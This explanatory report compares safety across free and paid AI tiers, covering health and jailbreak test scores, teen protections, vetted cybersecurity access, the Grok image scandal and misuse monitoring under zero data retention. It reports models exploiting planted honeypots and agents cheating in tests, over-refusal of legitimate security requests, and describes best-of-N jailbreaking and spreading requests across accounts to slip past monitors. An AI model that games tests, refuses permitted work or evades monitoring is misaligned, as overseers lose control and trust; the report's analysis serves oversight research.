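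Go subscribers have a stronger complaint. They could once choose the slower GPT-5.5 Thinking for difficult questions, as Plus subscribers could (OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*), but now they get Luna. In September 2026, OpenAI also moved Go voice conversations to a "mini" model, while Plus kept the full one (OpenAI's Hungarian release notes, *ChatGPT kiadási megjegyzések*).

In spring 2026, Google gave people without a Gemini subscription some access to Pro 3.1, the same model subscribers used, and general access to a faster model. Subscribers could send up to 30, 100 or 500 Pro prompts a day, depending on their plan. Free Gemini users could therefore put a few hard questions to the stronger model, which free ChatGPT users cannot do. Since the release of Gemini 4, Google has advertised access to Gemini 4 Argon, and usage limits four times those of the free tier, as benefits of its AI Pro subscription.

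Anthropic also keeps some of its stronger models for paying customers. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 was behind a paywall, according to NDTV's *OpenAI gives ChatGPT a smarter sharper default model free for everyone*.

### Who decides how carefully to answer

Some assistants use software called a router to choose which model answers each message, or how long the model thinks. A router can send a question about the capital of Peru to a cheap model and a question about drug interactions to one that reasons for longer. On a free tier, this could give people a stronger model when they most need it, without the provider paying to run it for every message.

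OpenAI used to switch some free users' questions to reasoning models automatically. Somatirtha, in *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Free Users to Cheaper Default AI Model*, citing Wired, reported that it had stopped doing this for Free and Go users and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Since August 2026 they have had a "Think" button instead, which gives Luna more time.

A button that adds thinking time helps only if the user knows that the question is hard. Someone who thinks their chest pain is indigestion has no reason to press it. ChatGPT Business, by contrast, has a setting that lets the assistant add thinking time by itself.

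OpenAI has also used routing to protect people in distress. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company had begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It is unclear whether this still happens on every tier, because OpenAI's current guide to its models doesn't mention it and lists only Luna for Free and Go chats. If OpenAI still reroutes free users in distress, it must send them either to a model they can't otherwise use or to some version of Luna.

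### Factual errors and health advice

The best evidence on whether the free model is less safe comes from August 2026, when OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT on the same day. Paying and free users were about to get these models, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a report on a model's risks and test results), gives scores for both. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest thinking level because most people use ChatGPT that way.

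OpenAI measured factual errors on three sets of difficult prompts: typical factual questions, conversations in which users had reported a mistake, and medical, legal and financial questions. Another language model with web access checked the answers. OpenAI reported the results as improvements on GPT-5.5 Instant, which both groups had used before.

OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on the medical, legal and financial questions, responses with at least one error were 62% less common with Luna than with the old model, and 68% less common with Sol. For every 100 faulty responses from the old model, Luna would have given 38 and Sol 32, so free users would have received about a fifth more faulty responses than subscribers. The gap was wider on the other two sets, where Luna cut the error rate by roughly 30% and Sol by roughly 60%, which left Luna's error rate about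 75% higher than Sol's.

The results show that free users had a less accurate model, though it was more accurate than the one they had used a month earlier. These prompts were harder than ordinary ones, so the results don't show how often users get a wrong answer.

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of tests for health conversations, grades answers against lists of criteria. OpenAI has adjusted the scores in the table for answer length, and higher scores are better. The GPT-6 scores come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI extended in September to cover Sol and Luna.

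| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 55.0 | 53.3 | 53.2 | 54.5 |
| Harder questions | 31.4 | 28.7 | 30.1 | 31.4 |
| Points on which doctors agree | 95.5 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 95.9 |
| Clinicians' questions | 54.0 | 44.1 | 60.8 | 60.8 |

In August the free model scored slightly lower on most of these tests and ten points lower on the kind of questions clinicians ask. A patient asking about a common symptom would probably notice little difference, but a nurse checking a complicated treatment might get noticeably better answers with a subscription.

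In the GPT-6 family, the gap had closed or reversed. That may partly reflect style, because GPT-6 Sol gave shorter answers than GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI says both models' shorter answers covered fewer of the details that earn points. The GPT-6 scores are also for the versions in Codex and ChatGPT Work (a tool for longer tasks), which may differ from those in ordinary chats.

### People in crisis

OpenAI also tested the August models in long simulated conversations, because some problems appear only after many messages. The simulated users were in distress or becoming too attached to the chatbot. They pushed the model towards unsafe answers and reacted to what it wrote. The score is the share of the model's messages that complied with OpenAI's safety policies.

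Luna scored 91.1% on self-harm and Sol scored 90.1%. They scored 97.7% and 98.1% on other mental health problems, and 96.5% and 96.1% on emotional reliance. A free user in crisis was therefore talking to a model that did about as well as the subscribers' model. On OpenAI's tests for teenagers, the two models' scores differed by at most 1.3 points in each of six categories.

The change of model mattered more than the tier. The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant had scored 96.7% on the self-harm simulations, meaning that 3.3% of messages broke the rules. With the new models, that share rose to 8.9% for free users and 9.9% for subscribers. OpenAI acknowledged that the drop for Sol was statistically significant, but said it had seen no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users. It released both models and promised to keep monitoring them.

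Earlier updates made an even larger difference. On a mental health test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.273 out of 1 and the October version scored 0.926. That improvement is far larger than what free users would gain today by subscribing, at least on this kind of test.

Outside researchers have found a gap between tiers in older models. In *Evaluation of Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Psychotic Prompts* (Shen and colleagues, 2025), clinicians rated answers from three versions of ChatGPT without knowing which version had written each one. All three versions were much more likely to respond inappropriately to prompts that reflected psychotic symptoms than to ordinary prompts, and the free version did worst. The study is valuable because it tested the free product itself and OpenAI did not do the grading, but it predates Luna,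 so the gap may since have closed.

### Harmful requests

A model can also be less safe because it is more willing to help people do harm. In August, OpenAI tested Sol and Luna on difficult conversations based on real ones, in eight categories such as violent crime, extremism and sexual content. Each model did better in four. On violent crime, Sol scored 95.9% and Luna 95.7%, while Luna was ten points better at avoiding gore.

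The differences were larger when the models faced jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's training to refuse. OpenAI used jailbreaks written by other AI models and measured how often each GPT-6 model refused to give unsafe help.

| Subject of the attack | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 89.5% | 77.0% |
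| Violence, severe | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Hacking | 79.8% | 87.5% |

Luna was easier to jailbreak than Sol on high-risk biology, where 26% of attacks succeeded against Luna and 14% against Sol. Luna was harder to jailbreak on hacking, but OpenAI warns that some of its higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests. A student learning to secure a website might therefore get less help on the free tier.

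The table may understate the gap if free users still have GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI did not include in this test. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks. That figure exaggerates the weakness of older models because the attacks were written to defeat them. However, OpenAI also changed its training to make the GPT-6 models more resistant, and a free tier that stays a generation behind may go months without such improvements.

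Neither set of tests included the classifiers that check conversations in ChatGPT, so the figures don't show how often a free or paying user would get harmful help. The classifiers may block many of the answers that a jailbroken model would give.

### Does a weaker model do less damage?

A model's answer to a criminal is dangerous only if it is useful. Giving free users a less capable model could therefore make the public safer, even if that model is easier to trick. The free model's capability matters because anyone can open a free account, and an attacker who is banned can try to open another.

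The argument is convincing for hacking. In OpenAI's August tests, Sol broke into simulated computer networks in ten of the twelve scenarios it attempted, and Luna in eight of thirteen. When asked to build attacks on recently disclosed software flaws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded up to 31.5% of the time, GPT-6 Sol up to 5.5%, and GPT-6 Luna never. Luna also resisted more of the hacking jailbreaks, so an attacker would have good reason to prefer the paid model. But OpenAI reserves its most sensitive hacking capabilities for vetted users, so a subscription alone doesn't unlock them.

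The argument is weaker for biology. GPT-6 Luna correctly answered 49.1% of a set of questions about problems in virology experiments, close to Sol's 50.6% and above OpenAI's warning threshold of 31%, which is based on how well human experts did. Jailbreaks on high-risk biology also succeeded nearly twice as often against Luna as against Sol. Luna did fall further behind Sol on three other biology tests, and answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. OpenAI classes both models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which in its framework means they might meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat.

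OpenAI similarly adapted its safeguards for Sol, Terra (the model between Sol and Luna) and Luna to what each could do, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). One check, introduced first for Sol and Terra, looks for patterns in a model's internal activity that suggest it is about to produce something harmful, and pauses the answer while another system examines it. Free chats may therefore have had fewer checks than paid ones because the model behind them was less capable.

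Smaller models may also be less likely to break rules without being told to when they work as agents, carrying out tasks with tools. In one test, OpenAI gave models difficult hacking exercises containing a planted weakness, known as a honeypot, that they could exploit instead of solving the problem. At its highest thinking level, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. None of the GPT-6 models tried.

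Results from the security startup Gray Swan seem to suggest the opposite. In its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, across 25 scenarios. Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, but these results are not a reliable comparison of free and paid Gemini. The two models come from different generations, and Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat on tasks, not how a chatbot treats someone who asks for advice. To find out whether Google's free users get a less safe assistant, a tester would have to give the same questions to a free and a paid Gemini account in the same week and record which model answered each one.

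## Which safeguards depend on who the customer is?

Safeguards often depend more on a customer's age, identity and purpose than on the price they pay. Teenagers get the same extra safeguards on ChatGPT's free tier as on its personal subscriptions, while a company that pays for the API has to build its own. OpenAI and Anthropic relax some restrictions for vetted customers whose work could also help an attacker, and paying alone doesn't qualify a customer for this.

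### Protections in the consumer apps

| Protection | Who can get it | Same on free and paid personal plans? | Works without signing in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Teens | Accounts that OpenAI believes belong to under-18s | Yes | Unclear |
| ChatGPT parental controls | A teenager and a parent or guardian who link their accounts | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT trusted contact | Adults | Yes | No |
| Claude crisis banner | People whose conversations a classifier flags | Probably | No, because Claude requires an account |

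OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a version of the assistant that switches on automatically, adds study tools and break reminders, and limits some content, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges, extreme dieting and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would also reduce the practical information about weapons it gives teenagers, even when they show no sign of violent intent (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*).

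In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating people's ages on its consumer plans, as well as using the date of birth they enter (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The system can move someone into the teenage version even if they signed up as an adult, and it also helps keep ads away from minors.

An adult whom the system wrongly classifies as a teenager can prove their age through Persona, an identity-checking company. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the selfie and ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Adults who don't want to share them can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage limits. Free and paying users have the same options, even on the $200 plan.

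ChatGPT's parental controls work only after either the parent or the teenager sends an invitation and the other accepts it. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or turn off features such as voice and image generation. Training on the teenager's conversations is on by default, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, but the parent can turn it off.

Parents can't read the conversations. OpenAI may alert them if trained reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm or signs of an eating disorder, or if it closes the account over conversations about violence. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI then tells the parent, but the alerts stop.

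As with ads, teenagers who don't sign in are harder to protect. heise online's *Youth protection* reported that OpenAI took no measures for teenagers who weren't logged in or who lied about their age. Age prediction can now catch some of those lies. The claim about logged-out teenagers conflicts with OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint, which favours treating people as under 18 when their age is in doubt.

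In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky say OpenAI should disclose how well it detects logged-out teenagers and false ages, how many families have linked accounts, how quickly alerts arrive and how often the system fails to send one. Their organisation, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, had not yet tested the new version when they wrote. It had rated ChatGPT "High Risk" overall after the first parental controls came out, and "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support. Torney and Radesky also argue that parental controls don't help most families, because parents don't understand them or don't set them up. If so, the automatic limits probably protect more teenagers than the controls do.

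An adult user can choose a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may notify if the user appears to be at serious risk of suicide. Automated systems flag the conversation first, and OpenAI warns the user that it may notify the contact. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send the contact a short message, which doesn't include the conversation. The warning resembles what Christakis recommended for human review in general.

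OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* excludes Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces. A student in distress therefore has a protection on a free personal account that they lack on the account their university pays for. This may be justified, since people might not want a crisis alert connected to an account their employer or university controls. But someone who uses ChatGPT only through work may never learn the feature exists.

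Anthropic bars people under 18 from its Claude app. It asks people to confirm their age when they sign up, flags conversations in which they say they are under 18, and closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors. For people in crisis, a classifier separate from the chat model can trigger a banner with local helplines. Once shown, the banner does not reappear for about two hours. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes the banner without limiting it to particular plans.

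### What developers have to add

A 15-year-old can't have a Claude account but may still use Claude through a tutoring app, because Anthropic allows developers to build products for minors on its API. Anthropic tells these developers to add age checks, content filters, monitoring and guidance for children, and to disclose that users are talking to an AI. It may also supply a child-safety system prompt (hidden instructions for the model), but warns that this isn't infallible.

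It is less clear how firmly Anthropic enforces this. Its child-safety guidance for developers says it requires the additional safeguards, but its guidelines for organisations serving minors say it "may ask" a developer to adopt them if the developer has a high violation rate. A developer who then refuses can lose the account. Anthropic also promises periodic audits, but a small app could presumably operate for some time before being audited.

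OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* likewise makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with the law. In March 2026, OpenAI published rules to help developers make their products safer for teenagers. A classifier can apply the rules to six kinds of content, such as graphic violence, harmful body ideals and age-restricted goods. Developers can use, change or ignore them. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) calls the rules a starting point and notes that they don't include all of the company's internal safeguards.

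The API still offers some protection, because the model keeps what it learned in training. In late 2025 Anthropic tested how its models responded to people at risk of suicide or self-harm, without the system prompt that Claude's app adds. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, and in 86% of longer scenarios. An app built on that model would start with much of this behaviour, but it would have the banner only if the developer built one. The developer's own instructions could also make the model's behaviour better or worse.

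### Fewer refusals for vetted security workers

A hospital's security team might ask a model to show that a flaw in the hospital's patient portal is exploitable. A criminal who wanted the patients' records might send the same request. A model given only the text has to refuse both or help both, but a provider that has checked who is asking can treat them differently.

OpenAI does this through Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, which has two levels of trusted access. The table, from the programme's help page, shows which models refuse fewer security requests at each level.

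| Access | Who can apply | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 models | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards, unless the workspace or API organisation also has Red | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |

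Applicants give OpenAI extra identification and explain their professional use. OpenAI may also ask organisations about their security capabilities and planned work. It considers the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A contract or purchase doesn't guarantee approval.

Approval also comes with limits, and some safeguards still apply. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular staff or projects, and each user then has to switch it on. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they can't offer the access to their own customers. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs a separate approval and a security setup that OpenAI has verified.

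The programme was originally meant for more than a short list of large companies. In April 2026 OpenAI said it was expanding an earlier version to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals can still get Blue, but their training opt-out doesn't cover Daybreak sessions.

### OpenAI's terms for Astra

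OpenAI became stricter with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating it had never given a model before. This meant that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it escaped the protections of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer.

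OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but at first limit its most advanced security work to a small group of testers. The group included the US government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure and companies already in the trusted-access programme, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

Everyone else would get a version with stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's tests with security jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it would refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assessed as higher risk, so it can use what it knows about a customer to tighten the rules as well as loosen them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that its safeguards might flag harmless work and interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to security.

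OpenAI said in September that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. By December, only Blue users in organisations that also had Red had received it. An independent researcher with Blue still had standard safeguards on Astra and could not apply for Red. With the later GPT-6.2 models, everyone who wanted fewer refusals needed Red.

### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic sells two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. On 9 June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for approved partners. Fable passes some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It does the same with some attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for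 Mythos.

Anthropic said Fable's safeguards would take effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It had set them cautiously and expected them to catch some harmless requests. The two models would therefore usually perform alike for most people. But because the 5% figure is an average, someone who writes security software might get the older model every day, even if a novelist never does.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists the same price for both versions, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Subscribers on Anthropic's most expensive personal plan could use Fable, but they couldn't get Mythos by paying more.

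Access to Mythos came mainly through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend computer systems. It started in April with about 50 partners, including large technology, security and financial firms. By June Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The US government also had access.

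Anthropic kept the same division with the 5.2 versions in November. Its *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5.2 as available to approved partners and tells interested customers to contact their Anthropic account team, which small customers may not have. It doesn't list any criteria for approval, so an outsider can't easily tell why one organisation qualifies and another doesn't. Both models also have special retention rules, even for large customers.

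Anthropic planned similar access for biologists. Selected researchers would get the model with fewer restrictions on biology, because a scientist developing vaccines may need information that could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Forrester lists approved biology researchers among the users of Mythos 5, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes the programme as access to a less restricted Fable 5. Both names refer to the same underlying model, so the researchers would notice little difference.

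There is less reason to expand access quickly in biology than in cybersecurity. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it within days, which makes knowledge of the flaw much less useful to attackers. Knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous can remain useful to an attacker for years, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than updating a browser.

### Adjustable filters and government versions

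Some business customers can change the filters around a model. By 2025, any customer using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud could change how severe hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content had to be before a filter blocked it. Customers needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off, and only "managed" customers, who worked directly with a Microsoft account team, could apply.

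There are good reasons to let customers turn the filter off. A company that helps social networks remove abuse needs a model to read abusive posts, and a police force may want summaries of violent crimes. Blocking this text would stop the work without protecting anyone. The model is also separate from the filter and can still refuse a request when the filter is off.

Google gave developers more freedom by letting them adjust similar filters in the Gemini API without applying for approval. But they couldn't switch off protections against content that endangers children.

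Government versions can differ in how they handle data, in what the model refuses, or in both. ChatGPT Gov, which OpenAI announced in January 2025, let US agencies run the assistant in their own Microsoft cloud, mainly so they could meet their security and privacy rules. Claude Gov, which Anthropic announced that June for US national security agencies, also changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic said the models refused less often when working with classified information, and it restricted access to agencies that operate in classified environments.

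Here the provider checks which institution the customer is and relies on that institution to supervise its staff. This provides accountability only if someone can investigate the institution. When work is classified, outsiders usually can't see how an agency used the model, and Anthropic may see less than it would with an ordinary customer.

### Should large organisations get the strongest tools first?

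The main argument for vetting is that it gives the provider information that a prompt can't. An approved organisation has a name, a contract and a reputation to lose, and the provider can find out whom to call when something looks wrong. Vetting doesn't guarantee that an organisation's staff are honest or its passwords are safe, and OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the extra checks won't prevent all misuse.

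There is also an argument for starting with large organisations. If a browser maker uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who could never join Project Glasswing. A few dozen well-chosen partners could protect billions of people this way, and supervising 50 organisations is much easier than supervising 50,000.

But this benefit reaches only people who use the partners' products. A regional hospital may depend on old software that no partner maintains, or on a system its own staff configured badly. Other AI developers will eventually release models with similar abilities, which attackers may then use against the hospital. If the hospital gets defensive tools a year after a bank does, its attackers may have better tools than it has.

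Individuals are in a worse position than small organisations, at least at OpenAI. A small security firm can apply for Daybreak Red, even if it is less likely to be approved than a large one. An unpaid programmer who maintains code that thousands of companies use can't apply, although a flaw in that code might do more damage than a flaw in any one company's systems.

The criticism that the programmes favour large organisations therefore applies more to the newest models than to the programmes as a whole. Thousands of individuals could get fewer refusals on OpenAI's earlier models, and they can still get access to GPT-6 Sol through Blue. A short head start for the defenders of widely used software is easy to justify, but it becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts, and neither company has promised a date by which small defenders will get the same access. The companies also don't publish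 how many applicants of each kind they turn away, which would be the simplest way to find out whether size matters more than trustworthiness.

### When Grok put image editing behind a paywall

In January 2026 xAI used payment itself as a safeguard for its chatbot Grok, which people can use inside X, Elon Musk's social network. In late December 2025 X had made it easy to edit other people's photographs with Grok. Users began asking it to show real women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the pictures publicly, often under the woman's own post, and some of them showed children.

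The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated these figures from a sample of 20,000 images. Its definition included people in swimwear and underwear, so many of the images would not have been illegal. Even a much lower figure would mean thousands of people were affected.

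On 9 January, Grok began replying to image requests in posts on X with a message that only paying subscribers could generate or edit images. But free users could still create images in Grok's separate app and on its website, and reporters found that X's own image-editing button also still worked for free users.

The British prime minister's office said the change had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". The European Commission, which had already ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok, said it didn't want to see such images with or without a subscription. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok that weekend. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened a separate investigation on 14 January.

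On 14 January, X said it had stopped all users, including subscribers, from using the Grok account on its platform to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It kept the paywall for creating and editing images through that account, arguing that the paywall would help hold people who broke the law accountable. The European Commission opened its own formal investigation on 26 January.

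X's argument about accountability has some merit. A payment usually leaves a record that can help the police identify someone, and a paywall discourages people who would make an image only if it were free. The paywall also limits how many people can use the feature, so it probably reduced the number of public images.

However, X can use a card payment to identify someone, but not to learn why they want the picture. Nobody reviewed subscribers' reasons or checked whether the person in the photograph had agreed. Holding the user accountable afterward also does little for a woman whose colleagues have already seen the image. Anyone who preferred not to identify themselves could use the free app instead.

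Checking a customer's identity works better as a safeguard for cybersecurity tools than for image editing. Vetting a hospital's security team makes sense because the hospital has a legitimate reason to attack its own patient portal, and the provider can check that the team works there. A subscriber to X has no comparable right to undress a stranger in a photograph, because that permission belongs to the stranger, who may not have an X account.

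## Can a company detect misuse without keeping customers' data?

A provider can check each request for signs of misuse and then discard it. This catches people who ask openly for something dangerous, but it can miss someone who splits an attack into many ordinary-looking questions. Detecting that pattern requires keeping some information about earlier requests, which conflicts with zero data retention (ZDR).

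OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite positions on this problem in the summer of 2026. By November, both offered systems in which the customer stores the record, the provider's software reads it, and the customer does most of the investigating.

### From a classifier to an investigation

Monitoring starts with a classifier that scores each request or response as it passes. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and blocklists that help it detect child sexual abuse material. But a company often can't tell from a single request whether it came from a criminal or a security worker.

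Other software can then compare stored requests from one account, or from several that seem connected. According to Axios, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could be ordinary research, but together they may point to a planned attack.

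Repeated attempts can also be a sign of misuse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. A system that keeps no record of earlier prompts can't detect this repetition.

Trained staff may read the flagged conversations next, because software can easily mistake a crime novelist's questions for a criminal's. If they confirm the misuse, the provider can restrict or close the account or, in rare cases, tell the police. If the culprit is using a customer's stolen password, the most useful step may be to warn the customer.

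### What each kind of account allows

The data a provider keeps determines how many of these stages it can carry out. The table shows how this applied at OpenAI before the new systems of 2026.

| Account | Text available for monitoring | Can software compare requests over time? | Can staff investigate the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, free or paid | Saved chats until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days | Yes | Yes |
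| API on ordinary terms | Logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm | Yes | Yes |
| API with ZDR | None after the answer, with exceptions | Hardly, because the safety checks judge each request separately | No, with exceptions |

OpenAI has to approve a customer for zero data retention (ZDR), and the customer then becomes responsible for making sure its own users follow OpenAI's rules. OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring. Like ZDR, it keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs, but it lets them keep using features that need storage.

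Even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI scans images and files for suspected child sexual abuse material and keeps images for human review if its classifier flags them. US law requires the company to report apparent cases, as OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains in a footnote.

Anthropic's exceptions are broader. According to its *API and data retention*, Anthropic may keep a ZDR customer's prompts and responses for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR, so it can know that a customer sent something suspicious even after discarding the text.

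A customer with ZDR can also have data stored without noticing. Some features have to store data to work, and Anthropic doesn't block ZDR customers from using them. If a law firm with ZDR uploads a contract through Anthropic's file service, the contract stays on Anthropic's servers until the firm deletes it or it reaches an expiry date. ZDR doesn't cover OpenAI's file service either.

### Why one request often reveals little

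Suppose one user in 100,000 is malicious, and malicious users are twice as likely as other people to send a certain kind of request. The odds that a particular user is malicious start at 1 to 99,999, and each such request from that user doubles them.

| Suspicious requests from one account | Chance that the user is malicious |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 | About 1 in 50,000 |
| 5 | About 1 in 3,100 |
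| 10 | About 1% |
| 15 | About 25% |
| 20 | About 91% |

A provider that closed accounts after one request would be wrong about 49,999 times out of 50,000. Twenty requests double the odds twenty times, multiplying them by 1,048,576. The odds that the user is malicious are then about 10.5 to 1, a probability of 91%. That justifies a closer look, but closing every such account automatically would still close about one innocent user's account for every ten or eleven malicious ones.

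The calculation assumes that requests are independent, meaning that, among malicious users and among everyone else, sending one suspicious request doesn't make a person more likely to send another. Real requests are rarely independent. A student with a security assignment may ask 20 related questions in an evening because each answer leads to the next. If those 20 questions carry only as much information as five independent ones, the chance that the student is malicious is about 1 in 3,100, not 91%.

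An attacker can also spread requests across accounts. If 20 requests come from 20 separate accounts, the chance for each account stays at 1 in 50,000 unless the provider can link them. This is why Anthropic wants to compare activity across accounts as well as over time.

Calculating the sum doesn't require storing text, because a running score for each account would be enough. The score would reveal much less than a conversation, and a provider could build it from classifier results like the ones Anthropic already keeps. However, it can't show whether a question about a software flaw and a later question about remote access concern the same company. Investigators who learn of a new kind of attack also can't use it to search last week's requests for that attack. The case for keeping text therefore depends on these harder tasks and is strongest for the models that can do the most damage.

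### Anthropic's 30-day rule

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring that prompts and responses from both models be available for 30 days. Both are Covered Models, Anthropic's term for models capable enough to warrant extra retention and access rules. Anthropic has since added the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both. The rule applies wherever customers use the models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

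The change made no difference to people on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Ordinary business customers didn't have to do anything either. The change did affect organisations with ZDR, which had to turn on retention in at least one workspace to use the new models. Their other workspaces could keep ZDR and the older models.

By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation if, for example, the automated systems had flagged it. The system recorded every access in a log that the reviewers could not change. Anthropic deleted the text after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty required the company to keep it.

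These limits were not enough for some customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. One leak would have spoiled the test permanently, even if Anthropic had deleted its copy quickly.

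Willing also reports that banks, health-care providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and European data protection law. This claim is too broad, since many European businesses lawfully use processors that keep logs for 30 days. Anthropic's account of the difficulty is more convincing. A bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its customers, change its contracts and audit the new supplier. Some of its material, such as privileged legal documents, may also be off limits to anyone without the right clearance.

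In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt similar rules, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span many requests. A competitor announced a different approach the following week.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), which it designed to find patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. The Wall Street Journal saw the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Microsoft was among the early testers.

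OpenAI began introducing the system in phases on 22 September, according to the consultancy Convective's blog post *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, which summarises OpenAI's technical guide. OpenAI also promised a white paper for September. The paper is now out, since OpenAI refers API customers to one of its appendices, but it may have been late.

In the version for ZDR customers, a classifier still checks each request first. If it refers the request for further checks, or if the request is part of a sample, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where the customer must keep them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is stored, but no copy of the text.

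OpenAI's software can later read these records together. If it finds a risk, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert, while the customer receives the full alert and can look up the conversations. OpenAI can restrict the account based on the alert alone. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal and choose to share the conversations as evidence.

In another version, called Private Retention, OpenAI stores the encrypted text on its own servers and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI said in August that customers would control the keys, so its staff could not decrypt the text.

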